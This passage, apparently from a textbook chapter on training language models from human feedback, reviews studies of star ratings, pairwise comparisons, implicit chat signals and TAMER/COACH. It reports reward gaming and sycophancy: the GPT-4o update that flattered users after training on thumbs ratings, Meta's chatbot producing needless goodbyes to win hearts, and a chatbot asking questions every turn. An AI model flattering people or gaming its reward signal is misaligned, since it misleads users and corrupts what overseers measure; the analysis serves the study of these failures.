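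The self-normalised objective needs the total probability of the log, which is too slow to recompute after every update of a neural network. Lawrence and Riezler recomputed it only at intervals, and in between used the total from slightly outdated parameters. In simulations, recomputing the total four times per pass through the data worked well, but computing it only once, at the beginning, was no better than leaving it out.

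Performance is measured here by F1, which combines the precision and recall of the parser's answers.

| Training | 995 human judgements | 22,765 simulated judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parser | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Supervised, entirely correct queries only | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| Deterministic propensity matching | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| Token feedback, normalised | 58.44 | 64.41 |

The one-point gain from human feedback is small but statistically significant over both the starting parser and the supervised method. In the larger simulation, though, training on just the correct queries as references achieved more than four fifths of the best gain. The token method is fairly similar, because the feedback for each token is either 0 or 1, so it amounts to supervised training on the tokens that users accepted.

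The test shows that people's judgements can work when the questions are narrow and have a right answer. Unlike shoppers, the nine users also knew that their task was to give feedback.

### What eBay's stars were worth

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues applied the method to user ratings from eBay, where Spanish-speaking visitors saw machine translations of English product titles. When visitors moved the mouse over a title, the page showed the original and invited them to rate the translation out of five stars. The log contained about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had five stars.

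To check the users' ratings, three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles, following written instructions. The experts hardly agreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.12, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Their average ratings had almost no correlation with the users' (−0.05). In one case, users gave one star to a title for bean seeds that the experts rated 4.66.

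Because the experts disagreed this much, the missing correlation doesn't prove that the users were wrong. But in a second check, three other annotators marked whether they agreed with each of 2,000 user ratings. Their kappa was 0.45, and by majority vote they accepted only 42.3% of the ratings. They tended to accept the high ratings and reject the low ones. A low rating may have been about the picture, the product or the delivery rather than the translation, and the log doesn't show which.

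The most direct test of the ratings was to train a generator on them. Kreutzer and colleagues started with a generator trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs, with no product titles among them, and then trained it on the logged ratings in several ways.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 28.38 |
| Deterministic propensity matching, real stars | 28.19 |
| Deterministic propensity matching, shuffled stars | 28.19 |
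| Reward model trained on the stars | 28.41 |
| All logged translations, stars ignored | 34.47 |
| Only translations with five stars | 34.35 |
| Random selection of the same size | 34.16 |

The second and third rows show that assigning the star ratings to translations at random made no difference to the result, so this method extracted nothing useful from the real ratings.

Training the generator against the reward model did some harm. The reward model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with held-out ratings, whereas the same network reached 0.88 when trained to predict sentence-level BLEU. Training the generator raised its predicted reward from 53.93 to 55.42, but BLEU barely changed and TER, which counts edits, worsened from 58 to 64. The reward model overrated translations with major faults, and training made the generator more likely to produce them.

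For the last three rows, the researchers treated the logged translations as references and combined supervised training with minimum risk training. BLEU rose by about six points, whether or not they used the star ratings. Selecting only titles with five-star translations had no significant advantage over picking titles at random, and using all the titles was at least as good. The gain came from exposure to product titles and to the Spanish translations that eBay's production system had produced for them. In effect, the new generator learned to imitate the old system. That is useful to anyone starting from a general-purpose generator, but it doesn't show that a company can use the log to improve on the system that produced it.

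The failure of these ratings, collected in this way, doesn't show that star ratings fail in general. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler later studied raters under controlled conditions to separate problems with how these ratings were collected from problems with star ratings themselves.

### Search queries as hints

eBay also had a second log. When someone searched in Spanish, the site translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles back. If a shopper typed "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), one of the results might use "cerradura" for lock, a different word from the one the shopper had chosen. After removing unsuitable entries, Kreutzer and colleagues had 164,065 cases in which a shopper had clicked on a title. They gave each word of a translation a reward of 1 if it matched a word in the query and 0 otherwise. They had to combine this with supervised training,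 since the generator would otherwise have learned to produce nothing but query words.

| Training | BLEU | Query recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 28.38 | 45.96 |
| All logged translations, queries ignored | 34.39 | 63.21 |
| Logged translations with query reward | 34.52 | 68.12 |

Query recall is the share of the shopper's words that appear in the translated title. The paper's text gives the total improvement as 12 percentage points, but its figures show 22. About 17 of those 22 points came from training on the logged translations, and the query reward added 5. BLEU rose by more than 6 points, of which the reward contributed 0.13.

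The 5-point gain in recall still put the new generator ahead of the production system it had learned from, whose translations scored 65.33. However, the generator was trained to increase this same measure, and nobody asked shoppers whether they preferred the new titles.

The reward is also closer to a fragment of a reference translation than to a rating. A click carries little information about the Spanish wording, and the training used clicks only to select titles. The useful part was the query, in which the shopper had written some of the words that a good translation should contain.

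### Cheerful chatbots

In conversation, people give other signals without being asked. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put more than 40 chatbots online and logged 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies for *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They then computed rewards from the text, including how positive the user's words were, how long the conversation lasted, how much the user typed and how often the user wrote "ha". Because they defined the rewards after collecting the data, they could test many of them on the same log.

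The algorithm, a form of Q-learning, estimates the future reward of each possible next word and favours the word with the highest estimate. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, some estimates will be too high by chance, and choosing the highest tends to pick those. A system learning from live use would try the word, get a poor result and correct the estimate. An algorithm learning only from a log can't test the word this way, so the errors build up.

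Jaques and colleagues dealt with this by penalising departures from the starting model. For each word, they added log p − log π to the scaled reward, where p is the word's probability under the starting model and π is its probability under the new policy. If training raises a word's probability from 0.1 to 0.5, this term deducts log 5, or about 1.6, whenever the policy uses the word. The deduction, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is a KL penalty. Without it, one chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" It was rewarded for asking questions, whatever the user did.

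Crowd workers then talked to the chatbots and rated them on five seven-point scales. Chatbots trained with the penalty had total ratings of about 14.0 to 14.7, against 11.9 for the basic algorithm without it. The researchers also trained chatbots on one reward at a time. The best of these, trained on the sentiment of the user's words, got a total of 15.4, while one trained on users' explicit upvotes and downvotes got 13.0. People had rarely used the voting buttons, even though the instructions told them to. Both totals are uncertain by about 1.5 points, so this is only modest evidence that implicit signals work better than votes.

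According to a footnote in the paper, the trained chatbots drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the starting model did, but their quality ratings were no better. The penalty's advantage over the other algorithms therefore came largely from avoiding damage. All the chatbots trained on these signals also became more cheerful and supportive. Users respond well to warmth, so one can't tell from a log of their responses whether a conversation was good or only pleasant.

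### Thumbs-up data in GPT-4o

The same problem appeared on a much larger scale in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT service, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

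OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

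Thumbs data was one suspected cause among several. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the new reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown. The company still considered the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried the new model on a small group of users in an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users and compares their reactions. The model did well in this test and in offline evaluations, but none of those evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

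OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs ratings among other measures, so the test relied partly on the same kind of judgement as the new reward, much as Ranzato's team had measured BLEU after training on BLEU. Users also give a thumbs-up moments after the answer, so the logged rating stays positive even if someone follows bad advice and regrets it a month later. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good.

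### Hearts at Meta

A Meta paper published the same spring, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reports the measurements missing from OpenAI's account. The researchers used the heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot, partly because it correlated with continued use. When a new user's share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This correlation may arise because people who already like the chatbot both give more hearts and keep using it.

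Users give a heart to only about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues built a training set of a million replies, in which they raised the share of hearts to 10% and labelled every other reply 0. A reply was therefore labelled 0 even if a satisfied user had closed the app without giving a heart. The reward model still predicted group behaviour well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. However, none of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the correlation was measured before any policy had learned to exploit the reward model.

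The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, varying only the weight on hearts. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
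| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is statistically solid. The 9.7% rise is less certain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 187 additional hearts per million replies. These results are much better evidence than eBay's that logged reactions contain a signal, because real users responded to the new policy as the reward model had predicted. The paper's introduction describes an increase of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with that increase scored 16% lower on helpfulness.

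The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. Han and colleagues found that replies became more positive in tone and used more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. The reward model also tended to give justified refusals low scores, since people seldom reward a chatbot for refusing. Filtering the data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to offset these low scores.

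The goodbyes arose because people often leave a heart when they finish a conversation. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and training then made the chatbot say goodbye more often. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them, and the version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes answered gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Han and colleagues propose rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would still allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation.

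## Ratings against comparisons in a controlled study

After the failure at eBay, it was still unclear whether star ratings could work under better conditions. In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues tested this with raters they recruited themselves. One group rated translations on a five-point scale, and another compared the same translations in pairs. The researchers measured how well the raters agreed, trained reward models on both kinds of judgement, and used those models to train a translation system.

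### The rating task

Two neural systems translated German sentences from TED talks into English. One was trained on general text, and the other was also trained on TED talks. The researchers picked 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but far apart on chrF, a metric based on shared sequences of characters. Most pairs should therefore contain a clearly better translation, which ought to make them easier to compare.

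Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). Fourteen others chose the better translation in each pair or ticked "no preference". All of them were fluent or native speakers of both languages. They saw the German sentence but no reference translation, as a user of a translation service would, and the instructions didn't define a good translation. To check whether each person answered consistently, the researchers showed 200 of the translations and 100 of the pairs twice, in different parts of the questionnaire.

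### Krippendorff's alpha

Raters who give nearly everything a 3 will often agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing two kinds of disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For ratings, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same translation. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the collection. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means that two ratings of the same translation differ, on average, as much as two ratings picked at random.

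In the earlier example, the strict rater gives three translations 1, 2 and 3 stars, and the generous one gives them 3, 4 and 5. Their ratings of the same translation always differ by 2, so the observed disagreement is 2², or 4. The six ratings form 15 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 60, so the expected disagreement is 60/15, also 4, and alpha is 0. Subtracting each rater's mean turns both sets of ratings into −1, 0 and 1, which raises alpha to 1.

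Standardization subtracts a rater's average and divides by the rater's spread, so it needs many ratings per person. If a shopper rates only one product title, the average is just that rating. Standardization also assumes that everyone judged translations of similar quality, which was true here because the students all worked on the same set.

A choice between two translations has no scale to standardize. For comparisons, the researchers used a version of alpha that depends only on the order of the possible answers, so the figures for the two formats are measured slightly differently.

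### How well the raters agreed

| Judgements included | Ratings, between raters | Ratings, self-consistency | Comparisons, between raters | Comparisons, self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, as given | 0.2308 | 0.4014 | 0.2385 | 0.5085 |
| All, standardized | 0.2820 | 0.4014 | – | – |
| Consistent raters only | 0.5059 | 0.5527 | 0.3912 | 0.7264 |
| Disputed items removed | 0.3236 | 0.3845 | 0.3519 | 0.5718 |

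The ratings in the last two rows are also standardized.

Agreement was low in both groups. An alpha of 0.2308 means that the disagreement about a single translation was 77% of what random pairing would produce. Kreutzer notes in her thesis that other evaluations of translations and generated text report similar values.

In the abstract of their 2018 paper, Kreutzer and colleagues say that standardized ratings were the most reliable. But their significance test found a difference only between raw and standardized ratings, so the lead of standardized ratings over comparisons (0.2820 to 0.2385) may be chance. The higher self-consistency of the people who compared may also be chance (p = 0.16). With so few raters, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −0.04 to 0.26, which is consistent with a slight advantage for ratings or a large one for comparisons.

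Filtering changes which format has the higher agreement. When the researchers dropped raters with low self-consistency, ratings scored 0.5059 and comparisons 0.3912. When they instead dropped the items that raters disagreed about most, keeping at least 70% of all items, comparisons had the higher agreement, 0.3519 against 0.3236. The first filter kept only 8 of the 16 people who rated and 5 of the 14 who compared, with a different cut-off for each group.

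The five people who remained in the comparison group were very consistent with themselves (0.7264) but agreed much less with one another. They seem to have had stable preferences that differed from person to person, perhaps because one cared more about fluency and another about missing words. If they had differed only through carelessness, they should have agreed with one another about as much as with themselves. Among the eight remaining raters, self-consistency (0.5527) and agreement with one another (0.5059) were nearly equal.

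A year later, in Heidelberg University's *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Riezler wrote that raters had agreed more on ratings than on comparisons, "contrary to common belief". He attributed this to standardization and filtering. Agreement was higher for ratings after inconsistent raters were removed, but it was higher for comparisons after disputed items were removed, and it was nearly equal in the raw data. A fairer summary would be that the study found no clear difference in agreement.

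The best evidence in favour of comparisons appeared only in Kreutzer's thesis. To put both groups' judgements in the same form, she converted the ratings into preferences, counting a translation as preferred whenever a rater had given it more points than its partner. Agreement between raters was slightly higher for these derived preferences (0.2569) than for direct comparisons (0.2385), but self-consistency was much lower (0.2800 against 0.5085 for direct comparisons). Judging by the variation she reports between raters, the gap in self-consistency is nearly four times its standard error and so unlikely to be chance. A derived preference depends on two separate ratings, and a slip of one point in either can turn a preference into a tie. It is therefore better to ask people directly which of two translations they prefer.

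### What made judging hard

The students found comparing translations slightly easier than rating them, with average scores of 5.69 and 4.8 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). Raters had trouble weighing different kinds of error against each other and judging long sentences that contained one serious mistake. Comparing was hard when the translations were similar, or similarly bad.

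All 14 raters preferred "multicellular communities" to "multi-tent communities". But they split eight to six over whether a pension plan should offer "something between two to 59 different funds" or "anything between two to 59 different funds". Both versions are clumsy, so a forced choice between them reveals little about the quality of either. For ratings, omissions caused some of the widest disagreement. One system translated only the first of two German sentences, as "Find out how you would survive." Some raters may have judged the sentence that was translated, while others marked it down for the missing one.

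Kreutzer also fitted a statistical model to separate how the rater, the sentence and the format each affected which system people preferred. The sentence accounted for about 19 times as much variance as the rater. The format mattered a lot for some omissions. One system translated a passage about persuading more people to play games as just "I have a plan for it." Kreutzer suggests that this can seem acceptable on its own, but not next to a complete translation. The format made little difference when both systems translated the name "Frau Drucker" as "woman printer".

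These cases show that removing disputed pairs raises agreement but also removes the close comparisons from which a reward model could learn fine distinctions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that pairs in which the rejected answer is always obviously bad may teach language models only coarse preferences.

### Training reward models on the judgements

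Kreutzer and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network on both sets of judgements. For ratings, they standardized each person's scores, averaged them across raters, rescaled the averages to between 0 and 1, and fitted the network to them by regression. For comparisons, they used the Bradley-Terry formula, with the share of raters who preferred each translation as the target.

Eight hundred translations are very few for training a neural network, so the researchers added 90,000 translations of general text with simulated ratings based on BLEU. About four fifths of the training batches came from these added translations. The researchers also trained reward models on simulated judgements of the 800 translations to see how well the models would do with noise-free ratings.

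They tested each reward model on 1,314 other translations by comparing its ranking with the ranking by TER, the metric that counts edits. A good translation needs few edits, so a good reward model's scores should have a strongly negative correlation with TER.

| Judgements | Reward model from ratings | Reward model from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | −0.2571 | −0.1307 |
| Human | −0.2193 | −0.1310 |
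| Human, filtered | −0.2341 | −0.1255 |

The reward model trained on human ratings did clearly better than the one trained on human comparisons, though both correlations are weak. With a test set of this size, chance would typically shift either correlation by about 0.03, so the gap is probably not due to sampling error.

Kreutzer and colleagues see these results as a sign that more reliable feedback produces better reward models. But reliability can't easily explain the gap between formats, because the gap was even wider with the simulated judgements in the first row. Those involved no unreliable raters, and both formats came from the same BLEU scores, so something other than the raters must have made the comparison model worse.

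One possible cause is the amount of data. Everyone read the same number of translations, but 800 ratings give the reward model 800 targets, while 400 comparisons give it 400. Kreutzer similarly notes that a single preference must be used to infer the quality of two translations.

The way the researchers simulated comparisons may also have affected the results. They put two translations' BLEU scores into the Bradley-Terry formula to get the probability that the first translation wins. Scores of 0.66 and 0.35 give a probability of 0.58, which is close to chance. Even a perfect translation against a worthless one gives only 0.73, because BLEU scores can't differ by more than 1. If the added general text used the same formula, most of the comparison model's training consisted of such weak preferences. Kreutzer observed that this model struggled to reproduce fine differences in quality. Multiplying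 the BLEU scores by ten before applying the formula would have made these preferences much stronger, so the weakness isn't necessarily inherent to comparisons.

### What the translation system gained

For the last step, the researchers took a German–English generator trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs of general text and tried to adapt it to TED talks. When training with a reward model, they sampled five translations per sentence. The table gives the BLEU score on TED talks.

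| Training | Human judgements | Simulated judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Logged ratings used directly | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model from comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model from ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| Unlimited direct scores | – | 32.5 |

Using the logged ratings directly helped little because the generator overfitted to the 800 translations in the log. Training with a reward model roughly doubled the gain. Human ratings did almost as well as simulated ones, which is encouraging after the failure at eBay. But the gain of 1.1 points is small next to the 5.5 points from unlimited simulated scores or the 7.3 points from training on 153,000 TED sentences with references.

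The two formats ended up only 0.3 BLEU apart. They ranked in the same order on two other automatic metrics, and the results varied little over three training runs, so the difference in scores is probably real. Readers probably wouldn't notice it, though. Google's raters had seen no improvement from a gain of 0.81 BLEU, and no human raters judged the final translations in this study.

More seriously, the study has no reward model trained only on the 90,000 simulated ratings, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 1.1 points came from the students. Some of it may have come from BLEU scores on general text, which require no human ratings.

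Riezler describes the reward model as trained on only 800 user judgements, but each of the 800 scores was an average over several people. With 16 raters and some items repeated, the study collected up to 16,000 ratings, but at most 7,000 comparisons. The researchers give no timings, so it is unknown how much rater time each format needs to produce the same improvement.

Even within the ratings, reliability was only weakly linked to better translations. Dropping half of the raters increased agreement from 0.2820 to 0.5059 but improved the reward model only slightly and left BLEU at 28.1. In her thesis, Kreutzer calls the general relation between reliability and later improvement an open question. She also warns that even reliable ratings can be inaccurate and mislead the system.

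### The argument for each format

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to construct a scale from people's choices between paired items. Riezler complains that researchers routinely cite Thurstone for the advantages of comparisons without offering evidence of their own. Thurstone's method shows that comparisons are enough to build a scale, but not that people give them more reliably than ratings. That has to be tested, and the answer may differ between translations, summaries and chatbot replies.

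Comparisons don't require raters to share a scale, and they still work when nearly everything is good. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best items often all get the top score, so ratings can't separate them. A person who has to choose between two excellent answers must look for a difference.

Ratings, unlike comparisons, show whether a text is good. They are also easier to collect in large numbers, and if a rater judges enough texts, standardizing that rater's scores can correct for strictness or generosity.

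According to Fageot and colleagues, most published studies favour comparisons, and they know of only one that favours ratings, by Wang and Shah in 2019. They do not count the 2018 Heidelberg study, which also favoured ratings for training reward models.

### The same data in both formats

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) made a fairer test possible in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by collecting both ratings and comparisons of the same pairs of chatbot responses. Annotators first rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and other qualities, then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

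The two formats largely agreed, with the strength of annotators' preferences correlating at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. This correlation may be somewhat inflated, since the same annotators made the comparisons just after giving the ratings. But when both responses had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, which supports the claim that comparisons capture differences too small to show on a five-point scale.

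Filtering had a large effect here as well. Agreement on the raw preferences, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa, was a moderate 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart. Keeping the judgements that agree is bound to raise agreement, so the higher value reflects the filter more than how well people agree when they compare.

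Wang and colleagues then trained reward models, all from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and tested them on RewardBench. This benchmark contains 2,985 tasks, each with a better and a worse response, and measures how often a reward model scores the better one higher.

| Reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings, by regression | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
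| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the Bradley-Terry penalty by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A penalty of 0.40 therefore stays at 0.40 for a pair rated "slightly better" but rises to 1.20 for one rated "much better". As a result, the reward model learns most from the pairs where people had the strongest preferences.

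A difference of 0.3 points between ratings and weighted comparisons is too small to mean much on a benchmark of this size. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format hardly matters as long as training uses all the information people gave. The drop to 91.5 when training uses only the direction of the preference supports this conclusion. It may also explain why ratings did better at Heidelberg, where people comparing two translations could not say how much better one was.

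The combined reward model did best, and further adjusting its parameters raised its score to 94.1, then the highest on the benchmark. Ratings and comparisons evidently contain partly different information. The regression model's predictions usually stay between 0 and 4 and mean the same thing across prompts, so an engineer can discard every response below 3. The adjusted comparison model's scores ranged from −33.50 to 2.654 on the benchmark, and make sense only relative to other responses to the same prompt.

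This is a better test of the formats than the 2018 study because it used the same prompts, responses and annotators for both. It still evaluates them against a set of comparisons, though, so it doesn't directly measure whether a chatbot trained on either kind of reward would serve people better.

### How much better

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that comparisons have a basic flaw because they leave out the strength of a preference. Suppose one chatbot corrects a dangerous medical error in a single answer, an improvement worth 100, while another polishes the style of two answers, worth 0.2 each. Counting wins favours the second chatbot by two to one, although the first chatbot's improvement is worth 250 times the other two combined. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only which response won can find the best model in every case.

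The Bradley-Terry formula infers a larger gap in quality when more people choose the same response, but agreement doesn't show how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone will prefer a corrected spelling to an obvious misspelling, and nearly everyone will prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula would treat the two choices as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one judgement per pair, so they don't show what share of people would choose each response.

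Ordinary star ratings don't fully solve this, since five stars are not five times as good as one. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected answers for more than 25,000 pairs. People reported that this took about 6 to 10% longer than choosing the better response. On new pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. The test somewhat favored the first model, because only that model had trained on what the test measured. The money was also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum also report gains on later benchmarks, including Arena-Hard, which uses difficult user requests.

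Their method is technically a graded comparison, since people still judge two responses side by side, which helped the Heidelberg students stay consistent. People also rate how large the difference is.

Fageot and colleagues avoid choosing between ratings and comparisons by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of average appeal. If this item has a score of 0.5, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a translation that scores 0.9 a probability of about 0.60 of getting a thumbs-up, and one that scores 0.2 a probability of about 0.43. Ratings and comparisons then contribute to the same set of scores, and the training data determines the imaginary item's score.

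In simulations with a fixed budget, collecting both ratings and comparisons was more accurate than collecting either alone when the order of the best items mattered most. Ratings can identify the promising candidates using little of the budget, and comparisons can then put those candidates in order. Combining them worked only when the algorithm concentrated the comparisons on the top items. The data were synthetic, so the results don't establish how people would behave.

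Common practice has changed less than these results might suggest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training on relative judgements as the norm, with ratings often kept only as additional information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit well with probabilistic models of choice. These are sound engineering reasons, but they aren't evidence that people judge more reliably by comparing. Some early projects with language models even let people mark how strongly they preferred a response on an eight-point scale, then trained the reward model only on which response they had preferred.

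## Learning from human comparisons in games and robotics, up to Christiano 2017

In work on games and robots, an agent is a program that plays a game or steers a robot. At each step it observes a state, such as the current screen, and picks an action. The first people to train such agents gave them rewards and punishments, and their experiments showed how hard these signals are to interpret. Researchers began using comparisons about ten years later.

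### Rewards from a chat room

*Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes a program that learned from users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people met in virtual rooms to talk and play word games. Researchers at AT&T Labs had placed the program, also called Cobot, in the world's living room, and in May 2000 they let it start acting on its own initiative. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic from the sports pages, introducing two users to each other or staying silent. Any user could respond by typing "reward" or "punish". A hug also counted as a reward and a spank as a punishment, but both carried less weight than the typed commands.

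Cobot used a policy-gradient algorithm with these signals as the reward. It learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room, so that a few enthusiasts couldn't determine everything it did. In five months it took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions.

Average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, was misleading here. Users grew bored with actions they had once liked, and satisfied users stopped giving feedback, so an agent that had learned what people wanted could receive less reward than before. Isbell's team found better evidence in the records of individual users. Many users showed no clear preference among the actions, but Cobot learned to match the preferences of those who did.

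### TAMER's model of the trainer

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that a person's signal differs from an ordinary reward. An agent normally has to maximise the sum of all future rewards, because a point scored now may be due to a move made long before. A human trainer already thinks ahead. For example, someone who punishes a Tetris agent for leaving a gap under a piece has considered the trouble the gap will cause later. The agent can therefore treat the signal as a judgment of what it has just done.

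Their framework, TAMER, learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. Each step of the algorithm has two parts:

1. If the trainer has given a signal h since the last step, compute the error h − Ĥ for the previous state and action, and adjust Ĥ to reduce it.
2. Observe the new state and take the action with the highest Ĥ.

When the trainer is silent, the algorithm leaves Ĥ unchanged, since the trainer may be distracted or satisfied. The agent can keep using Ĥ after the trainer has left. In most tasks the agent needs no random exploration, because repeated punishment lowers the prediction for a bad action until another action's prediction is higher.

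Ĥ is a reward model trained on ratings, but TAMER uses it only to pick the next action and doesn't add up its predictions over time. According to Knox and Stone's published instructions, the Tetris trainers practised for about 10 minutes and then trained their agents for about 15. In both test tasks, people without technical training could teach the agents, which reached a good policy in fewer attempts than agents learning alone.

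### COACH and the moving standard

TAMER works best if the same action in the same state always earns the same signal. Knox and Stone suspected that the signal changes because trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing the green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was bad, alright or good at the task, and it behaved that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same detour around the green squares. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

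For the same first step in the third round, people gave an average rating of 9.8 to dogs that had been bad, −18.3 to dogs that had been alright, and −10.8 to dogs that had been good. They evidently judged the step against what they had come to expect.

MacGlashan and colleagues describe this kind of feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the expected total reward after taking action a, and V is the expected total reward under the current policy. In the earlier translation example, "That is not important for me" has a reward of 0.6. If the generator always produces the sausage sentence, which has a reward of 0.2, switching to this translation has an advantage of +0.4. If it always produces "I don't care", which has a reward of 0.9, the advantage is −0.3. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage therefore praises a mediocre translation at first and criticises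 it once the generator has improved.

The dog experiment only partly supports this model. A dog that had always taken the detour did nothing new in the third round, so its advantage was zero, yet it received the most negative feedback on average. The difference between the alright and good groups was not significant. The experiment shows that people's feedback depends on the agent's current policy, but the feedback they gave did not match the advantage.

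COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is built on this idea. It changes the policy's parameters by the learning rate times f ∇log p(a|s), where f is the trainer's feedback. This is the REINFORCE update with f in place of the reward minus the baseline. The trainer supplies the baseline by judging each action against the agent's recent behaviour.

MacGlashan and colleagues showed the difference between COACH and TAMER on a small wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they trained it with many quick rewards to stay still when it saw a pink ball, and then to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

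Suppose the quick rewards had added up to a prediction of 5 for staying, and the prediction for moving forward was 3. TAMER treats a single reward of 1 as evidence that staying is worth only 1, so the error is 1 − 5 = −4. A large enough correction might lower the prediction for staying to 2.6, below the prediction for moving forward. In COACH, the same reward makes staying more likely, as any positive f would.

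COACH learned five behaviours on the robot in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them but failed on the two that combined earlier lessons. In one of these, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave one large reward. COACH could spread that reward over a long stretch of past decisions, which TAMER cannot do. A decision made a minute earlier still got about 83% as much weight as the latest one. The experiment demonstrates what COACH can do, but it isn't a fair comparison, because the trainer was one of the researchers and used techniques that COACH was designed to exploit.

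Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH, despite the "convergent" in its name, can settle on poor behaviour even when the feedback really is the advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges.

Like most methods that use human feedback directly as reward, COACH keeps no model of the trainer, so it learns only while someone is giving feedback.

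### Comparisons in place of numbers

In 2011 two European groups independently proposed training agents on comparisons. Dueling bandits had applied a similar idea to search engines two years earlier. But a robot or a game player makes a series of decisions, and the two groups chose different things to compare.

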